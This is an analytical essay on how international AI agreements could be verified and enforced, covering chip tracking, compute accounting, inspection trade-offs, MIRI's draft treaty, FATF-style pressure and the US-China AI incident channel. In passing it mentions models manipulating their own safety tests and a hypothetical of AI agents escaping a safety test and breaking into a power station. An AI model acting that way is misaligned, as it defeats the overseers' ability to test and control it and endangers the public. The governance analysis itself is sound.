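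Independent researchers could start building a database of public evidence on AI development now, without asking any state or developer for permission. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes one modelled on an IAEA database that gathers news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. An AI version could add patents and shipping records. It would have gaps, but a UN body or a group of governments could use it from the first day.

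### What chip makers and cloud companies could report

A chip maker could design its chips to report where they are. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 km from the server. Replies to several servers would narrow the area. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key to prove its identity, but MIRI warns that present security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and faking the chip's location.

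Chips that report their location would give outsiders a rough map of where the chips are without sending anyone into a building. The map would not show what a chip is computing. It would also take years to become useful, because makers would have to add the feature to new chips and wait for them to replace much of the old stock. Buyers might also distrust the feature. Harack and colleagues observe that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a country that bought these chips could not be sure that they reported only their location.

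Sales records are simpler, because chip makers know who their buyers are and cloud companies know how many chips each customer has rented and for how long. In the worked example, an outsider could learn from a cloud company's bill that one customer had reserved all 100,000 chips for 100 days, which no satellite could show. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its compute unless suppliers have something like a duty to identify their customers. Even then, a bill would not show what the chips were doing. Harack and colleagues note that people with substantial data about how hardware is running still find it very hard to say reliably what kind of computing it is doing.

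Governments can legally require suppliers to report, and the supplier's government may be much more cooperative than the owner's. If the United States ordered Nvidia and the American cloud companies to report, it could learn about chips in many countries that had never agreed to inspection. It would learn nothing this way about the Huawei chips at Horinger, and the more chips China makes for itself, the less the United States could learn about China. Other countries would also have to trust the United States to share what its companies reported.

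### What only the owner can show

Outsiders need the owner's cooperation to find out how a data centre has used its chips. The simplest method is to send people to count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can move the chips unnoticed. But a correct count doesn't rule out a forbidden training run on those chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, a way to check for secret runs. The owner logs every job the chips have done. Inspectors choose some of the jobs, rerun parts of them on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the results match the log. The owner then has to show that the chips' remaining hours are too few for a secret run.

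In the worked example, 100,000 chips running for 100 days give 240 million chip-hours. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 69 million of them at the same 40% efficiency. The owner would therefore have to account convincingly for at least 171 million chip-hours, or 71% of the total, to show that no run of that size had taken place. If a secret run could use the chips more efficiently, the owner would have to account for more.

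Inspectors could also restrict what the chips can do. Chips training one model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering customers' questions send out only short streams of text. The same study suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need to enter the building and monitor the wiring, but they would not have to see any code.

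Testing the model itself takes even more cooperation. Inspectors need to confirm that the owner has not substituted a weaker model, and they need to know what to test for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point to a practical difficulty with pay. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

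*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines methods of all these kinds into six layers. Three depend on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, could check compliance without the others, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. But a cheat could probably get round the hardware layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. The layers that depend on people could start much sooner. Intelligence is the only one of the six that a state can clearly carry out by itself. The study treats satellite images as a supplement to the six layers.

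### Promises not to hide

A state can make observation harder by interfering with satellites or concealing what they would photograph. Some arms treaties forbid both. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database from Uppsala University to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. All ten clauses that protect national technical means from interference are in bilateral treaties, including the main nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. All seven clauses that prohibit concealment are also in bilateral treaties. The researchers conclude that protecting this kind of monitoring in an AI treaty with many members would be new.

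The pattern may depend partly on how the database classifies treaties. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, also forbids interference with national technical means. Such clauses are a kind of consent. A government can photograph another country without one, but a country that has not agreed to one has made no promise to leave its data centres visible, and could lawfully hide whatever it was able to.

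The dataset also shows that bilateral treaties use the two parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, probably because dozens of states can't easily arrange to inspect each other. Institutions also use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see this as support for an AI inspectorate that relies mainly on continuous monitoring and sends people when something looks wrong. But remote monitoring can still require consent. The IAEA's cameras and seals are inside declared nuclear sites because the host let inspectors install them.

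### Why an honest state might refuse

A government that isn't cheating may still refuse inspectors because they would learn too much about its military. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this problem to explain why states spend enormous sums on weapons when they could agree to limit them and keep the money. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections. But inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. An agreement has to reveal enough to reassure one side without making the other side easier to defeat, and often no level of access does both.

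They set this out in a mathematical model. One state is tempted to arm in secret, and the other watches it. If the first state stays closed to inspectors, an agreement can hold only when the expected punishment for cheating is at least as large as the temptation. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, at which point everyone finds out. τ is the chance that outsiders notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value that the agreement preserves and cheating would destroy, G is what the cheat gains from the new weapons compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the right side is 5 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so the agreement holds only if outsiders have at least a 44% chance of noticing.

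Without inspectors, the chance of detecting AI development may be high when a state is building a huge data centre and close to zero when it starts a training run in an existing one. Inspectors would raise that chance. But in the model, what they learn may also weaken the inspected state in any later conflict. If it weakens that state too much, the other side does better by breaking the agreement and exploiting the information.

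Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in three periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. The most successful agreements of the time limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor for itself. In the third case, they argue, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. This explanation fits the disputes over presidential sites, and the reported eavesdropping shows that the fear was reasonable. It fits 1991 less well, because Iraq had weapons to hide then.

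The exceptions occurred when inspectors could learn what they needed without learning much else. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the trucks leaving through the gate. They did not have to see how the factory made its missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

### Applying the argument to AI

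Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. A large data centre is easy to see, like a missile silo, but it can mix permitted and forbidden work, as a biology laboratory can. The same chips might serve customers in the morning and a military programme in the afternoon. An inspector confirming the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the country can bring more chips into use, where its shortages are, and how a leading developer organises its research.

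Technology does not necessarily make this easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools which collect or process more information can help a state both verify an agreement and gain a military advantage over the other party. Daley thinks AI makes the problem worse. An AI system might infer the pace of a developer's experiments by comparing a series of reports, each containing only a total, with power data, satellite images and job advertisements. The state that hands over the reports must also worry about what a better system could infer from them five years later.

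Daley expects this to produce a vicious circle. Fear of spying makes a state release less data, the gaps leave the other side unsure, and the other side's politicians demand more access, which increases the fear. Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could say how often they might confuse a test with an earthquake, but that didn't settle how much doubt a government ought to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspectors.

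A state might refuse for a simpler reason. If it leads in AI and expects its lead to become permanent, it gains nothing by telling its rival what it is training. Daley acknowledges this and assumes that neither side is so confident. That assumption is doubtful for the United States in 2026, given how far Horinger lags behind Colossus 2. Better monitoring would not remove this reason to refuse.

### Checks that reveal less

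If secrecy is the main obstacle, privacy-preserving computing may help. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a scheme that would work roughly as follows:

1. While the owner's data centre is running, its hardware produces short codes that correspond to the exact data, software and model in use. The codes reveal nothing about the contents, but the owner can't later swap in different contents without the codes failing to match.
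2. The owner sends the real contents, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and continue to guard. The computers there check them against the codes.
3. The other state supplies its tests, which it may also keep secret. The neutral data centre runs them, and both sides learn only the result, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the codes. For chips without these features, separate devices could record the traffic between chips, and Harack and colleagues think that engineers might build and install such devices after several months of concentrated work. They expect it would take a few years of serious effort to make rules on data centres verifiable on a large scale. The MIRI study, however, calls a computing centre that rival states both trust "a tall order" and doubts that existing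 chips could withstand an attack by a determined government.

Daley proposes testing such systems for leaks before anyone relies on them, and letting the inspected state confirm what the other side has collected and kept. Recent experiments have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that leakage could be controlled across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Even a perfect check would not limit what the other side could work out from satellites and spies.

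Besides agreeing to a test, the owner would have to let both sides inspect all the hardware involved and monitor it afterwards. The scheme covers only the data centres that a state has declared, so outsiders would still have to look for undeclared ones.

How much a party risks by consenting to inspection depends on what outsiders already know. Harack and colleagues point out that if a rival's spies have already discovered everything an inspector might see by accident, the inspector does no further harm. The location of Colossus 2 is public, so a visit would not reveal it. A visit to a secret military data centre could reveal its location, so for such sites they suggest monitoring equipment that could verify the chips without disclosing where they are.

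## Proposed AI agreements and the states that refuse to join

Any group of governments can agree to inspect one another's AI developers. The benefit to them would depend on how much AI development happens in the countries that stay out, and on what the members can do about it.

### How much each country could keep out

*Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a market note from the Japanese bank MUFG, reports that the United States has about 75% of the world's frontier AI compute, China 15%, the European Union less than 5% and everyone else 5%. The bank credits Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve. The US and Chinese figures probably come from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large AI chip clusters. That count was incomplete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warned readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

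A newer estimate relies on customs records and domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves 18% for all other countries. The share that an agreement would cover is 100% minus the shares of those who stay out:

| Who stays out | Covered, on the 2025 figures | Covered, on the October 2026 figures |
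|---|---|---|
| European Union | 95% or more | no separate figure |
| China | 85% | 90% |
| United States | 25% | 28% |
| United States and China | 10% | 18% |

These figures count chips by location. China's share is smaller when counted by ownership. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which may make up a third of all the compute in China, and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The difference matters for consent because, if Malaysia joined an agreement and China refused, inspectors could still visit a Malaysian data centre that rented its chips to a Chinese developer.

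An agreement that covered 90% of the world's compute could still fail. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips. One percent of that is 171,000 chips, which could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 17 days if they ran at 40% of their maximum speed. Ten percent is 1.7 million, about as many as OpenAI was using in December 2025. Epoch AI points out that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers. A country with a tenth of the world's chips could therefore in principle match a leading company by putting all of them into one project, though it would first have to take them from many owners and customers.

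A small share also becomes more useful over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, and the same 171,000 chips could train it in 15 hours.

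### Making it expensive to stay out

Governments already use the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to put market pressure on countries that do too little about money laundering. The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other governments created the FATF in 1989. Its standards are recommendations, and no treaty obliges anyone to follow them.

Teams of experts evaluate each country's laws and how well they work. A country that does badly, for instance by falling short on 20 or more of the 40 recommendations, usually gets a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF draws up an action plan with it and may put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. FATF can put countries that do not cooperate on the "black list". It then urges other governments to make their banks take extra care when dealing with those countries, or to take stronger countermeasures.

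FATF has only 40 members, but most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies that carry out the same evaluations. A government that joins one has agreed to let the evaluators in. A government gains little by staying out, because FATF treats refusal to take part in a regional body as a reason to review a country. Foreign banks can read any warning FATF then issues, even if the country has kept the evaluators out.

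FATF does need its own members' consent. They decide by consensus which countries to list, according to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025), whose country has been through the process. China and the United States are both members, so each could probably block its own listing. In 2023 FATF suspended Russia's membership over the war in Ukraine but did not list the country.

The lists seem to change laws. Morse (2019) found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that listing significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. According to SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*, FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and territories by October 2024, and 85 of them had made the required reforms and left the process. Four more left the grey list in October 2026.

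The evidence on financial flows is more mixed. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) compared flows before and after FATF published its decisions. It found that grey-listing cut banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, mostly in developing economies, and that only 40% to 70% of the loss came back after a country left the list. A 2021 IMF paper had put the fall at 7.6% of GDP (cited in Basel Institute on Governance, 2025), while several earlier studies found little or no effect. Part of the disagreement comes from timing, since banks often pull back during the evaluation, before any listing. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the listing itself.

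Neither result shows that criminals launder less money, which Lagarda and Verastegui say they did not test. In the world's least developed countries, FATF's evaluators rated 84% of the results they assessed as having low effectiveness, according to ANI's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A government can pass a law to get off the list and then barely enforce it. An AI list could similarly lead countries to set up safety agencies that never visit a data centre.

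### From money laundering to AI

Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of FATF's risk group, proposes adapting this system for AI in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026). Wagman argues that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure already spread around the world. Governments would agree on a few basic norms, and independent panels from the public and private sectors would judge whether states and companies met them. Those that did would get market access and cooperation, and the others would face rising costs.

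Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a way for the two countries to start cooperating without trust. They would agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research or models getting better at manipulating their own safety tests, rather than negotiate a general speed limit for AI. When the signs appeared, both countries would slow or stop specified kinds of development. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying becomes the better choice.

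Wagman's proposal still needs consent from both powers, and Wagman describes an understanding between them as essential. A wider group such as the G20 would apply the market pressure afterwards, and it would mainly affect other states.

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and others, proposes an international AI organisation that would certify jurisdictions by checking whether each government supervises its own AI developers properly. The organisation would not have to inspect the developers itself. Members would ban imports of goods that relied on AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to sell that jurisdiction specialised chips. Civil aviation works similarly. The UN's aviation agency audits governments' safety oversight, and other governments can keep out airlines from countries that supervise them badly.

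An uncertified country would not need to agree to anything and could carry on as before, but it would lose customers and chips. However, customs officers cannot tell whether a carmaker used an uncertified model to design an engine, and a ban would not easily stop people from downloading a free model. Chinese developers already give away models that American companies use.

The more serious problem is that market pressure works best on a country that needs the members more than they need it, and the United States and China are the two largest markets. Iran and North Korea have far smaller economies, yet they have been on FATF's black list for years without giving way. A group without the United States would have one strong source of leverage, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. But Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence and would be very unlikely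 to use that leverage.

The United States is much better placed to pressure China and is already doing so, but for a different purpose. On 15 November 2026 it signed a declaration with nine partners, including India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, on protecting AI supply chains from "hostile actors". On the same day the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). China objected to "exclusive groupings".

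Such restrictions would lead China to consent to inspections only if it believed that accepting inspectors would end the restrictions. After 1997, Iraq had little reason to believe that accepting inspectors would end the embargo against it. If the restrictions are meant to keep China behind regardless of what it does, they give China no reason to admit inspectors.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is much stricter than the market schemes. It would stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary.

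Under the draft agreement, members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval, and smaller ones would be allowed without it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the ban would stop members from training models like those already free to download elsewhere. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, since otherwise the same number of operations would produce a stronger model each year.

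Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would take about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a secret run large enough to be banned would be impractical on one such group of chips. They would take only 18 days to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so owners of small groups could still carry out some runs that require approval without seeking it.

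The draft gives inspectors unusually strong rights. Before a training run that needs approval, the developer would show them its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The inspectors could not take data away. A central technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

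These rules would apply in every member country. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10<sup>23</sup> operations would need permission from both Washington's inspector and Beijing's. France would have consented to this by joining, but it would have far less say than it has at the IAEA, where 35 countries sit on the Board.

At first, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council that runs the agreement. Its decisions to act would need consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's actions. The Council would also approve challenge inspections, so the draft's third article appears to let either country block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's Executive Council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries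 continue their own intelligence work and verification alongside the common system.

### What the draft would do to outsiders

Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once the United States and China have agreed. Members would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country that still refused could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and might face sanctions and visa bans. If it was working towards superintelligence, members could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The first article would commit every member to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against such projects.

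Refusing to sell chips needs no consent from the buyer, though it might break trade agreements. Attacking the buyer's data centre, by contrast, would enforce a limit the buyer had never accepted, and would be unlawful unless the Security Council authorised it or the attackers could claim self-defence. An agreement between the United States and China would at least make Council action possible, since neither would be likely to veto it, though Russia still could.

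Smuggling makes denying chips less effective. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. However, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which suggests that a country cut off from foreign chips can't quickly replace them. Few hold-outs would have a chip industry close to China's.

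Most countries do not recognise Taiwan as a state, but the agreement could not work without its chip factories. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for AI. Access to a site depends on the body that controls it, whatever that body's legal status.

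The draft includes measures to deal with almost every hold-out except the United States and China, the two that matter most. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about others, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The measures against outsiders therefore make sense once both powers have signed, but they cannot bring in either one. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign, and that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement.

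### An agency that countries join in stages

Other proposals would require less at first. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, which would inspect the systems of any project above a certain level of capability or compute. They suggested that companies first follow the agency's likely rules voluntarily, and that individual countries then adopt them before the agency is created.

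A staged plan could start with the hotline that the United States and China agreed on in 2026. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposes a shared list of the worst risks and a reporting window of about 72 hours. Aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with similarly narrow, practical measures. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, propose that experts from both countries compare methods for testing models, without making binding promises or discussing export controls. They think this could lead to a wider international framework.

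After that, countries might declare their large data centres, then let inspectors count the chips, and finally accept visits to sites they had not declared. Each step would need fresh consent, so a government could try one without committing to the next. The agency could use the early steps to train staff and learn which checks work. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged route to the treaty they propose, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

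Supplier countries could reward those that went further. In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", under which the United States and its allies would share AI's benefits with countries that accepted safety rules. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", the American plan that led to the IAEA, which still inspects some equipment because countries accepted checks in order to get it. The United Arab Emirates is a plausible candidate because it is planning a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies, and Washington could make inspections a condition of selling it the chips.

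However, governments can stop at the least demanding stage. The IAEA opened in 1957, but its Board did not approve the Additional Protocol until forty years later, and countries may still decline it. Wagman cites estimates that AI could surpass people in most fields as early as 2030. By then, governments might have only a hotline and some technical talks in place.

The leading AI powers might also ask for the exemption from inspection that the five recognised nuclear powers have. The agency would then have no right to inspect in the two countries that hold about 82% of the world's AI compute. It would mainly check the countries least able to build a dangerous model.

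Still, a staged agency is the only one of these designs that can start with what the two governments have already accepted. It would probably move slowly until an accident frightened them, but by then it would have staff and procedures ready.

### Deterrence without an agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states might restrain each other without a treaty. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

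If one country came close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage the project. They could begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself. A government that expected this would see little point in racing for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this already described the situation between the great powers fairly well. To make it more stable, they wanted governments to spell out how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities.

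A state can be threatened without its consent, so a hold-out cannot escape the threat by refusing to sign. But each side has to know what would provoke an attack and be able to show that it is not doing those things. The three therefore also recommended more transparency and some form of inspection, which does need consent.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. They pointed out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this scheme threatens a preventive attack on a country that has not attacked anyone. Destroying data centres on American or Chinese soil could start a war between nuclear powers. A government might reasonably doubt that its rival would take that risk over a computer program, in which case the threat would not deter it.

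Detection may be an even bigger weakness. A nuclear state can see missiles coming, but a training run in an existing data centre may be over before outsiders notice it. A rival that waited for proof might act too late, and one that inferred a training run from the size of the building might attack a site that was only running existing models for customers. Even a successful strike might achieve little if the developer had copied the model elsewhere.

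Supporters can reply that spies can learn more than satellites can, because AI companies employ thousands of people and store their plans on ordinary office systems that a capable intelligence service could probably break into. This is a fair point about companies in 2025, but a government that took the threat seriously would put its project under military security. Both sides would then know less about each other, which would raise the risk of a mistaken attack.

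MIRI's draft also ends with forceful measures, but its members would first agree on a limit, a way to check it and a procedure for settling disputes, partly to keep anyone from acting on a false alarm.

### The sovereignty objection

The American government opposes international control of AI largely on grounds of sovereignty. It argues that foreign officials, especially those who answer to its rivals, should not decide how the country develops a technology on which its wealth and defence will depend.

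Agreeing to inspections is itself a use of sovereignty, however. In a 1923 case about the Kiel Canal, the world court called the right to make treaties an attribute of a sovereign state. The United States has accepted Soviet inspectors at a missile plant and OPCW inspectors at its chemical plants. It also lets FATF evaluate its financial controls, and FATF's members adopted the latest report in October 2026. An American president could accept AI inspectors on similar terms, with limits on what they could see and a right to withdraw from the agreement.

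That reply works for countries that join, but it is much weaker for a country that faces sanctions for breaking a limit it never accepted. The best argument against such a country is that its neighbours are sovereign too, and an AI system that escaped control would not be confined to its territory. Those neighbours are entitled to stop trading with it and to monitor it from outside. Whether they may do more depends on how certain and how imminent the danger is, and experts disagree widely about both. The sovereignty objection is therefore strongest against the last steps in MIRI's draft and against sabotage, and weakest against a voluntary agency.

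### Could anyone check that China was complying?

In September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejected any pact with China to slow AI. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War and said China had already refused to slow down.

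Nobody can yet verify a broad promise not to build dangerous AI. Research is the hardest part to verify, because a few people can test a new method without a large data centre. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. They are reassured by their estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but that many people would be hard to track in a country that does not want them to talk.

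Inspectors could at least partly verify a narrower promise. With access, they could count the chips in a declared data centre now and make a large secret training run there much harder. China depends heavily on foreign chips, which leave some trace in trade records even when they are smuggled. Coe and Vaynman's model shows that the chance of catching a cheat does not have to be close to 100%. The actual chance is unknown and would depend mostly on how much access China allowed.

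China would have the same doubts about the United States, which has far more compute in which to hide a secret training run. An agreement would have to open American data centres to inspection as well, and Sacks does not address this. If the United States will not admit Chinese or neutral inspectors, it can hardly blame China alone for the lack of verification.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the two leaders did not need one yet and could start by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also called for more dialogue. Such talks require no inspectors, so the difficulty of verifying an agreement is no reason to refuse them.

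## Mediation between AI rivals when one side is unwilling

Governments that distrust each other can discuss AI without letting in inspectors, but their talks may stall or never begin. A mediator can carry messages between them, suggest terms and privately find out what each would accept.

A mediator depends on the parties much more than a monitor does. A monitor can photograph a data centre, estimate its size and publish the result even if the owner objects. A mediator has to learn from each government what limits it could accept, and a government will speak frankly only if it trusts the mediator to keep its secrets from the other side. Both governments then have to agree to the terms.

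The main proposals for AI agreements focus on inspection. MIRI's draft treaty includes a procedure for settling disputes, but that procedure would not bind a state that never joined.

### Offering help and getting it accepted

The United States and China are both parties to the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Under Article 3 of each, any state outside a dispute has the right to offer mediation or good offices (help in getting the two sides to talk), even during a war, and neither side may treat the offer as "an unfriendly act". Norway or Singapore could therefore offer to mediate between Washington and Beijing over AI without asking anyone's permission.

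Mediating does require the parties' permission. Under the same conventions, a mediator's proposals are only advice, and the mediator's role ends as soon as either party or the mediator declares that the proposals have failed. A government that accepts mediation can also keep preparing for war unless it agrees to stop.

A party that refuses to talk to its rival is often still willing to talk to a mediator. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Iran would not negotiate directly with the United States, but it did talk to Algeria. Algerian diplomats carried proposals between the two governments. Algeria then issued the final terms as declarations, which each government accepted separately, without meeting to sign them. Iran released the last 52 hostages in January 1981.

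Pakistan once did a similar job for Washington and Beijing, which had no diplomatic relations in 1971. It passed messages between them and helped arrange Henry Kissinger's secret visit to China that July.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China now discuss AI directly. Their officials held a first dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, where China also objected to American restrictions on its AI industry (Pakistan Today, *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, 2024). Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

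In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). Days later Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House text, quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), describes the channel as bilateral.

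The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Bessent leads it with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and they had held a first session by the time of the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The arrangement is convenient because the two meet regularly anyway, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks too. It survived one such dispute in November, when the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and China threatened countermeasures. Both leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

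Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had already set a limit on such exchanges in September, when he said "I'm not looking to open it up" and argued that the United States was at least a year ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

The main addition in November concerned military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The second wording would allow an AI system to choose targets once a person had launched the operation.

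The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so there is no text to show which version the leaders meant. In his published remarks, Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise also had no inspectors, but the White House put it in writing.

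United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November.

### When an accident looks like an attack

No third party has a role in the incident channel, and either government can stop answering it. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

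Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the newspaper that the two sides do not need to trust each other before using the channel, only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. He is probably right about sending a warning, but the receiving government still has to decide whether to believe it.

Suppose AI agents built by an American company break into the control system of a Chinese power station. Washington calls Beijing and says the agents escaped from a safety test. Beijing has no way to tell whether this is true or a cover story. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

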